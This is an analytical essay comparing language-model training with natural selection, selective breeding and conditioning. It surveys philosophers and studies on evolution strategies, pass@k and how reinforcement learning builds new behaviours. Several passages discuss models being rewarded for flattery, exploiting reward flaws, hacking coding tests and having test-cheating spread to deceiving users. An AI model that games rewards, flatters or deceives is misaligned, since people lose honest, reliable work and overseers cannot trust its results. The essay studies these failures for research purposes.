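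Critics worry that this makes functions too common. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson answers that scattered rocks are not a population, because one rock's survival doesn't affect another's. The two circuits in Varma and colleagues' account of grokking do affect each other. Both contribute to the same output, so as one grows stronger, weight decay can shrink the other. Two circuits that handle unrelated tasks may be more like the rocks, with little effect on each other's survival.

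On this account, to say that a chatbot has a circuit "for" agreeing with users means that the circuit won out over rivals, such as one that worked out the right answer, because it produced agreement. Such a circuit can produce agreement perfectly while the chatbot fails to do what its developer wanted. Garson leaves open whether competition between synapses counts as natural selection. The effects of a cognitive pattern can explain why a model has it whether or not training counts as natural selection.

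Training most resembles ordinary reproduction when a developer copies a model's saved weights exactly, trains the copies in different ways and keeps the best. All three of Lewontin's conditions then hold, but the population may contain only a few models.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes populations as more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, individuals vary widely, copying is faithful, success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck, and small changes usually have small effects on fitness. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because copying introduces no new variants, although some viruses spread better than others. Identical copies of a released chatbot are marginal for the same reason.

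Boudry and Friederich apply this to how AI systems develop from one model to the next. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so a model's features do not come from a few parents as an animal's do. Developers can also redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution mostly works by small modifications. Above all, developers can partly predict the effects of their changes. By these standards, the succession of models is only weakly Darwinian, even though it meets Lewontin's conditions.

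### Where training departs from natural selection

Gradient descent edits one network, while evolution works on many organisms at once. A species can keep two versions of a gene for thousands of generations, or split into two species with different solutions to the same problem. A network has only one value for each weight, so an update overwrites the old value. A network can still hold rival solutions in separate circuits, as Varma and colleagues found in their half-grokked networks. But if training erodes a useful pattern, no other copy of it exists unless the developer saved an earlier version of the network.

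Mutations occur regardless of whether they would help, whereas the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would help most. This difference grows with the number of weights. In a model with $n$ weights, the part of a random change that lies along the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ of the change's total length. For a billion weights, that is about one part in 30,000. Policy gradient methods lose some of this advantage because they have to estimate the direction from a sample of responses.

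Every update can also change every weight, whereas natural selection can add only a little information to a genome in each generation. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection encodes in a thousand generations.

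Natural selection also shapes the brain only indirectly, through a genome of about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, while training sets a network's weights directly. Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference affects which motives result. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but a genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when faking friendship is safe, so genes that made people real friends were a simpler solution. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate conversational habits, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect real friendliness to be less necessary.

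This claim about efficiency suggests that training favours compact solutions less strongly than evolution does. If so, training would more easily produce Mallen's optimal kludge, which has a separate motive for each setting. Grokking and emergent misalignment count against this, since in both cases gradient descent tends to find a general solution even though the network has room for a narrow one. Neither result shows whether this tendency is weaker than evolution's, because nobody has measured the two on the same scale.

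Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that gradient descent can only adjust the weights within a fixed design, while natural selection can try whole new ways of building an organism. In AI, people do that part of the search when they choose a network's architecture.

The last difference is that people choose what training rewards and can change it. In nature no one sets the criterion, and what selection favours can even reverse. Kaj Sotala, who has written on genetic fitness, describes bacteria in which selection sometimes favours making a toxin and its antidote, and at other times favours no longer making them. A developer can hold the reward steady, or correct it after noticing that a model is being rewarded for cheating.

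Yudkowsky and Soares think people exaggerate this control. In another supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they write that humans developing AI play the role of natural selection, not of an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. They are right that nobody writes the circuits. But developers, unlike natural selection, can look at a model, predict how it will behave elsewhere and change the test, though only for behaviour they notice or anticipate.

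### Breeding and domestication

In selective breeding, unlike natural selection, a person chooses which traits to select for. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considers breeding the better comparison to training for this reason, and thinks it leads to a more tentative conclusion. If people carefully bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expects the resulting humans would probably be friendly across the current range of human abilities. He thinks the process might break down only at abilities far beyond that range.

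Evidence from dogs gives this some support. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a stronger hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and the breeds that do are mostly ones people deliberately selected for aggression.

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, replied with the example of tigers. A tiger's orange coat is conspicuous to humans, but its prey can barely distinguish orange from green, so their eyesight created no selection pressure for green fur. Similarly, breeders of pugs and bulldogs got the looks they wanted along with unwanted breathing problems. On this view, developers can shape only what they test, and an AI system can vary in many more unexpected ways than a dog.

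Another critic thought this reply was a counting argument that ignored neural networks' inductive bias towards simple functions that fit the data. The critic thought the real danger was that developers don't know which data would lead to the behaviour they want. The staff member agreed that networks have this bias towards simple functions, but doubted that it is strong enough to remove the problem.

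The tiger and the pug do show that a criterion can leave some traits unconstrained, as CoinRun also does. How far those traits vary depends on the learner, and breeding is a poor guide to this because a dog breeder starts with an animal whose range of variation is already familiar. The comparison with breeding also understates what training can do to a language model. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation and can't put an idea such as honesty into a dog's genome, whereas a base model already represents the idea and later training can connect it to the model's behaviour.

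In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that selection at a different level, between competing AI systems, would meet Lewontin's conditions and so favour selfish systems that seek power. Boudry and Friederich reply that domestication is also selection, but people can select for docility. The genes of domestic animals are still "selfish" in the technical sense that they spread by being copied, but the animals need not be selfish. They argue that a competitive market need not produce selfish AI either, as long as people choose the systems and prefer obedient ones.

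They agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", that is, reproduce and compete without human supervision. The domestication argument also relies on buyers and developers being able to recognise the trait they want. If they mistake flattery for helpfulness, they can reward flattery without intending to.

### Conditioning and learning within a lifetime

The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in *Selection by Consequences* (1981) that one kind of explanation applies at three levels. Natural selection shapes species through the consequences of their traits for survival, reinforcement shapes an individual's behaviour through the consequences of earlier behaviour, and cultures keep practices that help the group. A rat presses a lever because pressing was followed by food in the past, so the explanation doesn't need to refer to future food. The reinforcement explanation of AI behaviour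 likewise accounts for a behaviour by its past consequences.

Whether conditioning is literally a kind of selection depends on how selection is defined. In 2001 the philosopher David Hull, the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behavioural scientist Sigrid Glenn proposed a definition meant to cover evolution, the immune system and conditioning. They defined selection as repeated cycles in which things are copied with variation and then interact with the environment in ways that cause some variants to be copied more than others. They noted that the products of conditioning, unlike genes, do not pass to later organisms.

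In conditioning, it is hard to identify anything that gets copied. The philosopher Ruth Millikan treats one lever press as a copy of an earlier one, much as one stretch of DNA is a copy of another. Garson thinks it may be more accurate to say that the animal keeps one disposition rather than another, which does not require copying. He also reports that Hull and colleagues' definition of selection excludes competition between synapses.

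Garson's description suits policy-gradient training better than Millikan's. The model samples each new response using weights that earlier responses have altered, rather than copying an earlier response, so what persists is a disposition. Dispositions also compete, because the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must add up to one. This competition makes training resemble selection, even though responses do not reproduce.

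Quintin Pope argues that AI training should be compared to a person's learning rather than to evolution. Evolution changes the genome only slightly in each generation, while a brain learns constantly. At two updates per second, a brain would make over a billion updates in 20 years. Almost all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, except for what humans pass on through culture. The genome is therefore more like the choice of architecture and learning method, and lifetime learning is more like the training run.

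The brain also resembles a language model in how it learns, since both plausibly combine prediction with reinforcement and both adjust connections directly. The main weakness of the comparison is that people can't choose what their own brains find rewarding. A child may find bullying rewarding whatever the parents want, whereas a developer decides what earns a model reward. Breeding is closer to training in this respect, because the breeder chooses the criterion, but it doesn't adjust connections directly.

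### What human evolution shows

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that an AI will not end up wanting what its developers trained it to do. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily because such food was scarce, but the same taste now leads people to eat Oreos and Doritos. The small gap between what humans wanted and what had helped them survive grew once technology gave them new options. Similarly, Soares expects that an AI's helpfulness today probably won't carry over.

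Pope objects that evolution couldn't correct a taste for ice cream, because there was none in the ancestral environment and so nobody lost offspring by liking it too much. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argues that AI developers, by contrast, can penalise a model for behaving badly. This works for situations that developers can reproduce in training, but it doesn't help with options that will exist only after release, which are the ones that worry Soares.

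Pope also objects that each person's brain learns from scratch in the world it is born into, so modern humans are not ancestral humans moved to a new environment. A modern person and a hunter-gatherer are like two training runs on different data, and comparing them doesn't show how a single trained system would behave in a new environment.

This objection depends on how much of what people want is already in the genes. In reply to a question from CuriousApe11, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to understand AI risk, said he thinks evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, including its reward function. He described an opposing school, including the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that gives lifetime learning a smaller role, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school. If genes specify motives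 fairly directly, evolution is a reasonable analogy for training. If they mostly specify a learner and its rewards, evolution is more like the developer, and the useful comparison is between what a brain finds rewarding and what the person comes to value.

Sotala distinguishes a weak and a strong claim that people base on human evolution. The weak claim is that a system's behaviour may shift by some unknown amount when its circumstances change. The strong claim is that history shows AI behaviour will by default shift catastrophically. Sotala accepts the weak claim but rejects the strong one, because people still act mostly on the drives they always had. For example, modern readers can follow the motives in *Gilgamesh* or Homer, and many people still want children.

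One critic replied that old drives can lead to radically new actions. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people eventually wiped out smallpox, driven by the same curiosity, fear of death and concern for others that their ancestors had. A drive that doesn't specify a method can produce behaviour that evolution never tested. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the aim and supported the doctors. If an AI extended its motives in that way, we would probably be happy with the result.

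Both are right about smallpox. The example shows that behaviour can change a great deal while the underlying motives stay recognisable, so a big change in behaviour isn't enough to establish the strong claim. But Sotala's reassurance assumes that we share the original motives, which is uncertain for a trained model.

Human evolution is also a single case, so it can't show how often selection for a result fails to produce a desire for it, especially under a different algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves doubt that evolution would produce the same values if it ran again from jellyfish. Experiments on trained networks, such as those using CoinRun, don't rely on the doubtful comparison between evolution and training, and researchers can repeat them with different rewards and data.

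### Training language models by evolution strategies

Researchers can also compare the two kinds of process directly, by training the same language model with an algorithm closer to selection. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this with models of up to 8 billion weights. In each round, the algorithm makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to the weights of each, and scores the copies on a task. It then combines them:

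$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n,$$

where $Z_n$ is the copy's reward after subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. The model moves towards the noise in copies that did well and away from the noise in copies that did badly. Each copy always chooses its most probable next token, so all the variation comes from the weights.

The method is still some way from natural selection, because no copy survives and the next round starts from a single blended model. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the rule as an approximation to a gradient, as Frank's and Sourbut's results would lead one to expect. But the method does not use reinforcement in the strict sense, because it scores a whole set of weights and never calculates how to make a particular successful response more likely.

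The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven models. GRPO is a policy-gradient method like PPO, and its column shows the better of two settings.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
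| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the policy-gradient methods separately for each model but used the same settings throughout for evolution strategies, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour evolution strategies. Their population of 30 was surprisingly small, since earlier work had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. If the search had to explore billions of independent directions, 30 random samples per round should have failed. Their success suggests that many different changes to a pretrained model can improve it on a given task.

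They also report a difference in behaviour that matters more for the three explanations. Policy-gradient training tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless they added a penalty, while evolution strategies kept the model's behaviour reasonable. They attribute this to the way evolution strategies raise the average score of many copies of the model, each with noise added to its weights. An exploit that needs very precise weights would fail in most of the copies and so earn little reward. An exploit that survived the noise would still spread, so the protection is partial at best. If the difference holds up, two algorithms with the same reward can install different behaviour.

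Later studies found that training algorithms differ in how many solutions a model keeps. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained models on two sets of mathematics problems, using evolution strategies and GRPO. Evolution strategies improved the chance of a correct answer on the first attempt, and gave a better chance than GRPO of at least one correct answer in several attempts. GRPO seemed to concentrate on a narrower set of successful methods, which resembles the collapse onto a few solutions that Sinha and colleagues attribute to maximising expected reward. Both algorithms were raising reward, so the narrowing must depend partly on how they raised it.

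Evolution strategies may also do more damage to what a model already knows. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that models got steadily worse at an earlier skill as they trained on Countdown. The weights moved about 1,000 times as far as under GRPO in the same number of steps, and far more of the network changed. This fits the point about random directions, since most of the noise in each copy is unrelated to the task and averaging 30 copies removes only some of it.

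The study attributed the forgetting to this movement, but it tracked only one earlier skill. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* questions that explanation and suggests that weights can move a long way without widespread changes in what the model does. This also matters for the efficiency explanation, because the experiments on emergent misalignment measured efficiency by the size of the change in the weights. That measure may work for comparing two solutions found by gradient descent, but it may not work across different algorithms if one algorithm adds a lot of movement that has little effect on behaviour.

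## Whether a behaviour must occur before training can install it

Reinforcement learning updates a model on its own rollouts, so it cannot directly reward something the model never does. That is why behaviour C, the best of the three in the earlier example, stayed rare for so long. Researchers disagree about how much this limits training. Some think training only reweights behaviours that the base model already has. If so, a behaviour's origin lies in the base model, and reward explains only why it spread. Others think training creates new behaviours in small steps, because each update makes slightly different rollouts likely and the next update can build on them. In that case, reward also helps explain a behaviour's origin.

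If training only reweights behaviours the base model can already produce, a developer could find out what a reward might bring out by sampling that model many times before training. Those samples would miss some of the behaviours that later appear if training also builds new ones.

### Sober and Neander on natural selection

Philosophers of biology have had a similar argument since the 1980s. Elliott Sober holds that natural selection explains why a population is full of animals with some trait, but not why any particular animal has it. He compares it to a room open only to children who can read at a certain level. The entry rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not how any of them learned.

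Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, gives the strongest form of the argument. Birch considers an organism that has trait G rather than trait B, in a population where selection favoured G. According to Sober, selection explains why this organism has G only if the same organism would have had B had selection favoured B. It would not have, because its parent had G and under different selection would have had either no offspring or offspring with G. This assumes that the organism could not have had a different parent.

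Karen Neander objects that complex traits evolve in many steps, and selection at one step changes which variants can arise at the next. A lens is much more likely to evolve over a light-sensitive pit if most of the population has such a pit than if only one animal does. Selection therefore affects which traits appear, as well as which ones spread. Sober can accept part of this because, as Birch notes, even on his view selection may explain why a type of trait arises in a population.

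Birch rejects Sober's test for a different reason. Suppose leaves on the line in London and a drivers' strike in Paris both stop someone from travelling from London to Paris. Removing either obstacle alone would not have got the traveller there, so Sober's test implies that neither explains why the traveller is stuck, which is absurd. Experiments on training face the same problem. A chatbot might never correct its users both because the base model never samples corrections and because raters would mark them down. Changing the reward alone would then not produce corrections, even though the reward is one of the obstacles.

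A neural network passes Sober's test anyway, because training repeatedly edits the same network, whereas an organism keeps the genome it started with. If the reward had been different, the same network would have ended up with different weights and different behaviour, so reward can explain why this particular network behaves as it does.

Sober's point applies to a single rollout, because the reward arrives afterwards and so can't explain why the model produced that rollout. Earlier rewards can explain it if they changed the weights in a way that made it more likely, which is Neander's point about cumulative selection. Suppose a behaviour needs three unusual steps, each with an independent probability of one in a thousand. The whole behaviour then has a probability of one in a billion, and will probably not appear in a million rollouts. But if easier tasks reward each step separately, training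 might raise each step's probability to 90 per cent. The whole behaviour would then have a probability of about 73 per cent before training had ever rewarded it.

Neander's account therefore fits training better in principle. Most of the evidence on how often training works this way in practice comes from models that solve maths and coding problems.

### Comparing models over many attempts

The usual way to test whether a model has gained an ability is to give it many attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

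$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over a set of problems. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average has a 92 per cent chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If training lowers its success rate to one in ten thousand, that chance falls to 2.5 per cent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths, code and visual problems. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva maths benchmark, for example, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run,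 the first-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text's tokens high probability on average. On two competition problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the answers the base model was most likely to give. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from the base models and could not go beyond them.

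*Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that training mostly reorders next-token options that were already plausible under the base model, even where the base and trained models disagree most. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's final output probabilities but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Training may still produce new behaviour, because a response can be new even if every token in it was plausible. If the base model would have chosen each of 20 tokens one time in ten, it would have produced the whole sequence about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, and training that promotes all 20 tokens makes that sequence common. Perplexity can hide such changes because it averages over all the tokens in a response. A 1,000-token answer containing ten tokens that each had a probability of one in a thousand is $10^{30}$ times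 less likely than if those ten had been certain, but its perplexity is only about 7 per cent higher.

There is also no clear line between "rare" and "absent". A language model gives every possible response some probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would solve any problem given astronomically many attempts. For explaining training, what matters is whether a solution is likely to appear within the number of rollouts in the training run. Training can reinforce a solution that the base model finds once in 200 attempts, but not one that it finds once in $10^{20}$.

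### Why the measures disagree

Some of the base models' apparent lead depends on how researchers run the test. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. At the usual limits on response length, only one of the nine met a statistical standard for beating its base model with few attempts per problem and falling behind with more, and it did so narrowly. Three of the four models from the earlier study failed to meet the standard. These failures are weak evidence against the effect, because a test with 1,000 problems would often miss a small one.

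The limit on response length can by itself change the result. Base models tend to ramble, so a tight limit cuts off more of their answers, which the test then counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31 per cent of the base model's answers and 12 per cent of DeepScaleR's, and the base model never took the lead. At 16,000 tokens it appeared to lead, but the difference could have been due to chance. At 32,000 tokens its lead was statistically clear.

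Yang then used the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. Two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model after somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, while two with 7 billion showed no clear loss. The base model therefore has an advantage in some cases, but reinforcement learning does not always produce this result.

The average also hides large differences between individual problems. The base model solved two of the competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Among the hard problems that the base model could barely solve, the success rate fell to zero on 2 to 3 per cent. It rose several-fold on most of those that the trained model could still solve. On the problems it could no longer solve, the trained model kept giving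 the same wrong answer, which was often the base model's most common one. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the model usually failed to finish it.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes how learning to solve some training problems makes a model worse at others. Training tends to reinforce solutions to problems the model already solves often and neglect problems it rarely solves. The policy-gradient formula predicts this, because a solution gets positive updates only when the model samples it.

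These losses don't show whether training created any new strategies. A model could learn a new strategy for some problems while losing the ability to solve others, and its average at 256 attempts could still fall. A better test is to take problems that the base model cannot solve and examine how the trained model solves them.

### Abilities that appear during training

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, ran such a test using puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions written in it. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, made 128 attempts at each puzzle in one family and solved none of them.

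The first method rewarded only programs that passed every test. No program did, so all the rewards were zero and the model learned nothing. The second method gave partial credit for each test passed. The model improved for about 100 steps, then stalled with almost no complete solutions. The third method, which worked, began with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1 per cent of the programs passed every test. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family of problems.

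Zero successes in 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles does not rule out a success rate of one in ten thousand. With 768 rollouts per training step, even that rate would produce a success about every 13 steps. But the model stalled without partial credit and learned with it, which is hard to explain if reward only amplifies complete solutions that already occur. Partial credit reinforced incomplete solutions until the model occasionally produced a complete one, which the stricter reward could then reinforce. This closely matches Neander's account.

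Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled what the base model knew by training it from scratch. The model learned to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". Reinforcement learning then trained it to reduce long strings to a single letter, with a reward that depended only on the output's format and whether the final letter was right. The model could not solve the harder problems one rule at a time within the 256-token limit, so it needed shortcuts.

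With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 62.5 per cent of the easiest problems, 6.25 per cent of those at the third level, and none at the two hardest levels. The trained model reliably solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. There were only 16 problems at each level, but the solutions are more informative than the scores. At first the model mostly got better at applying single rules. After about 5,000 rounds of training it increasingly combined rules, for example turning "bae" directly into "a". By about 12,500 rounds these combined steps were more common than single ones, although the original training data contained none.

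The base model supplied the parts of these steps, and reward helped determine which combinations existed by the end of training. Sampling produced many skipped steps, some valid and some not, and 60 per cent of the training problems were short enough to solve in the ordinary way. The result also depended on whether the original training had taught the model to chain simple reductions together. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. The trained model found valid shortcuts within 16 attempts that the original model rarely found in 1,024, and it used them on a type of problem for which training had never required them.

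Longer training may also help. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a long training run by Liu and colleagues that improved results on letter puzzles where the base model did poorly. But ProRL also produced one of the two small models that fell behind their base models in Yang's test. Longer training can apparently add an ability in one area and narrow the range of problems the model can solve in another.

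Researchers disagree most about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, reports that it can, and that the ability to combine skills transferred to a task where the model had learned only the separate skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that training on solvable parts can produce complex reasoning that the base model lacked. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, reinforcement learning greatly improved individual maths skills, but models usually failed when a problem required two of them together, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

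In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a model on problems with three to five linked parts. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning data had included problems with two linked parts, but not at all if that data had covered only the separate skills. They note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

The studies may disagree partly because only some of them gave the model intermediate steps to learn from. Sun and colleagues gave partial credit, and Abdulsalam and colleagues mixed in easy problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' unsuccessful model went straight from separate skills to problems with three linked parts, with no reward for linking two. Reinforcement learning seems to build new behaviour when a series of rewarded steps leads to it, and otherwise mostly to make existing behaviour more or less likely. Sun and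 colleagues' comparison supports this, because the same model stalled on the same puzzles without partial credit and learned to solve them with it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not test whether rewarding two-part problems first would have helped their model.

### Training on written examples

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need the model to produce a behaviour first, because someone else supplies the text. In the three-behaviour example, the policy-gradient push on behaviour C was tiny because the model almost never sampled it. If the training data contain an example of C, the push on its score $z_C$ is instead

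$$\frac{\partial \log p_C}{\partial z_C}=1-p_C,$$

which is almost exactly 1, since C's probability $p_C$ is only one in a billion. With a learning rate of 1, about fourteen copies of the example would make C the most common of the three behaviours. The rarer a behaviour is, the weaker the push from reinforcement, while imitation pushes hardest on the text the model finds least likely.

Experiments show a similar contrast between reinforcement learning and training on written solutions. Yue and colleagues tested a model that had learned from reasoning written by a stronger model, a method called distillation. It beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried, unlike the models trained by reinforcement. Yang trained one base model in several ways and tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts each. All four versions trained by reinforcement learning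 fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while the version trained on written solutions stayed ahead throughout.

Past reinforcement can't explain how every behaviour began. If a chatbot learned to flatter by copying written examples, later rewards might strengthen the behaviour, but they don't explain its origin.

Imitation can also teach less than it seems to. Yuan and colleagues found that training on the same data by next-token prediction did not produce the new combined skills or their transfer to another task. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' string-rewriting experiment, fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions improved performance faster than reinforcement learning at first, but then levelled off. The fine-tuned model also took many more invalid shortcuts.

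Fine-tuning on successes copies everything in them, including mistakes that happened not to matter. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. Suppose the model makes $G$ attempts at a problem and $n$ succeed. If a shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures, the net push on it is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so reinforcement makes it rarer. Fine-tuning on the four successes would teach the shortcut, since it appears in half of them. Imitation can introduce a behaviour that the model would never have sampled, but reinforcement is better at separating the useful parts of a behaviour from the rest.

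### Removing a behaviour from the samples

The most direct test would be to prevent a behaviour from appearing in the rollouts, leave the reward unchanged, and check whether the model learns it anyway.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues have come closest to this. Their model did arithmetic with 11 symbols in place of numbers. In "evaluation" problems, it had to find the result of applying several operations to a starting value. In "inversion" problems, it had to find the starting value from the result. The model could work forwards, applying the operations in order, or backwards, undoing them from the end. Working forwards suits evaluation, and working backwards suits inversion.

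Fine-tuning used forward solutions only for one set of models, backward solutions only for another, and a random mixture of both for a third. All three sets then went through the same reinforcement learning on longer problems, which rewarded correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the longer problems.

| Strategies in the examples | Inversion: before → after | Evaluation: before → after |
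|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 10.7 → 11.0 | 97.1 → 99.3 |
| Backward only | 38.9 → 96.0 | 11.9 → 11.6 |
| Both | 27.1 → 94.1 | 64.3 → 97.1 |

Working backwards would have earned the forward-only models far more reward on inversion problems, but they never learned to do it. They barely beat chance (about 9 per cent for a guess among 11 symbols) before or after training. The models that had seen both strategies quickly learned which one to use for each kind of problem. Reward alone does not explain the difference, because it was the same for all three groups.

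The experiment falls short of the ideal test because it withheld the strategy by changing the fine-tuning, which also changed the networks' weights. Backward reasoning might have been harder for the forward-only models to learn even if they had sampled it a few times. Training was also fairly short, at 500 to 1,000 steps, and included a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini hacked more after training only on honest solutions, probably because the reasoning in those solutions still focused on passing the tests. The forward-only arithmetic models had no comparable backward reasoning to build on. So the training samples may not need to contain the complete behaviour, as long as they contain something that leads to it.

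A stricter test would start with one model that can use both strategies and, before each update, discard every rollout that works backwards. The starting weights and the reward function would be the same as in an ordinary run. If backward reasoning still became more common, it would have to do so through weights it shares with the rewarded behaviour. No published study appears to have done this. The string-rewriting task would suit this test well, because a program can recognise every combined step and discard the rollouts that contain one.

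## How training installs behaviours that it never rewarded

Every update to a network changes weights that the model also uses for other prompts. Training can therefore change a behaviour that never earned a reward and never appeared in a rollout. These cases are hard to explain by efficiency, selection or reinforcement, because each explanation usually assumes that the behaviour helped to earn a score.

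### Why one update changes many behaviours

Suppose the model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$ and the response has advantage $A$. The update moves the weights along the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. For a different response $y'$ to a different prompt $x'$, the log-probability then changes by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \alpha A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

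The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If this overlap is positive, rewarding one behaviour also makes the other more likely. If it is zero, the other behaviour doesn't change, and if it is negative, the other becomes rarer. The reward affects only $A$, while the overlap depends on how the network computes the two responses. The approximation holds for small steps of plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's share of the sum.

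A model's tendency to cheat on coding tests might be $3s + a$, and its tendency to deceive people in chat might be $3s + b$, where $s$, $a$ and $b$ are weights. The gradients over $(s, a, b)$ are then $(3,1,0)$ for cheating and $(3,0,1)$ for deception. The cheating gradient's dot product with itself is 10, and its dot product with the deception gradient is 9. Rewarding cheating therefore raises deception nine tenths as fast as it raises cheating, even if training contains no chats. If training also includes chats that penalise deception equally strongly, the two changes to $s$ cancel. Deception then becomes rarer, while cheating still becomes more common, but at a tenth of its earlier speed.

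Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to offspring together, so when a useful gene spreads, its neighbours spread with it, even if they are useless or slightly harmful. In Sober's terms, there is selection for the useful gene but only selection of its neighbours. Sexual reproduction gradually breaks these links by shuffling pieces of chromosomes. Networks have no such shuffling, but varied training data can separate a rewarded behaviour from the ones that accompany it, as the penalised chats do in the example.

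When training installs a behaviour it never rewarded, pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, is often a closer comparison than neighbouring genes being inherited together. Behaviours with overlapping gradients often share a computation, whereas neighbouring genes may have unrelated functions.

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned biologists against assuming that every trait exists because it was useful. Their essay, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, is named after the tapering triangular spaces between the arches under the domes of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome set on rounded arches leaves such spaces, although the mosaics at St Mark's fit them so well that they look designed for the purpose. Gould and Lewontin objected mainly to biologists' method. When one explanation of a trait's usefulness failed, biologists tended to look for another,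 and seldom considered growth, linked traits or chance. Researchers may be tempted to explain trained models the same way, because it is easy to imagine how almost any behaviour might have improved some score.

### Longer answers from a division in the formula

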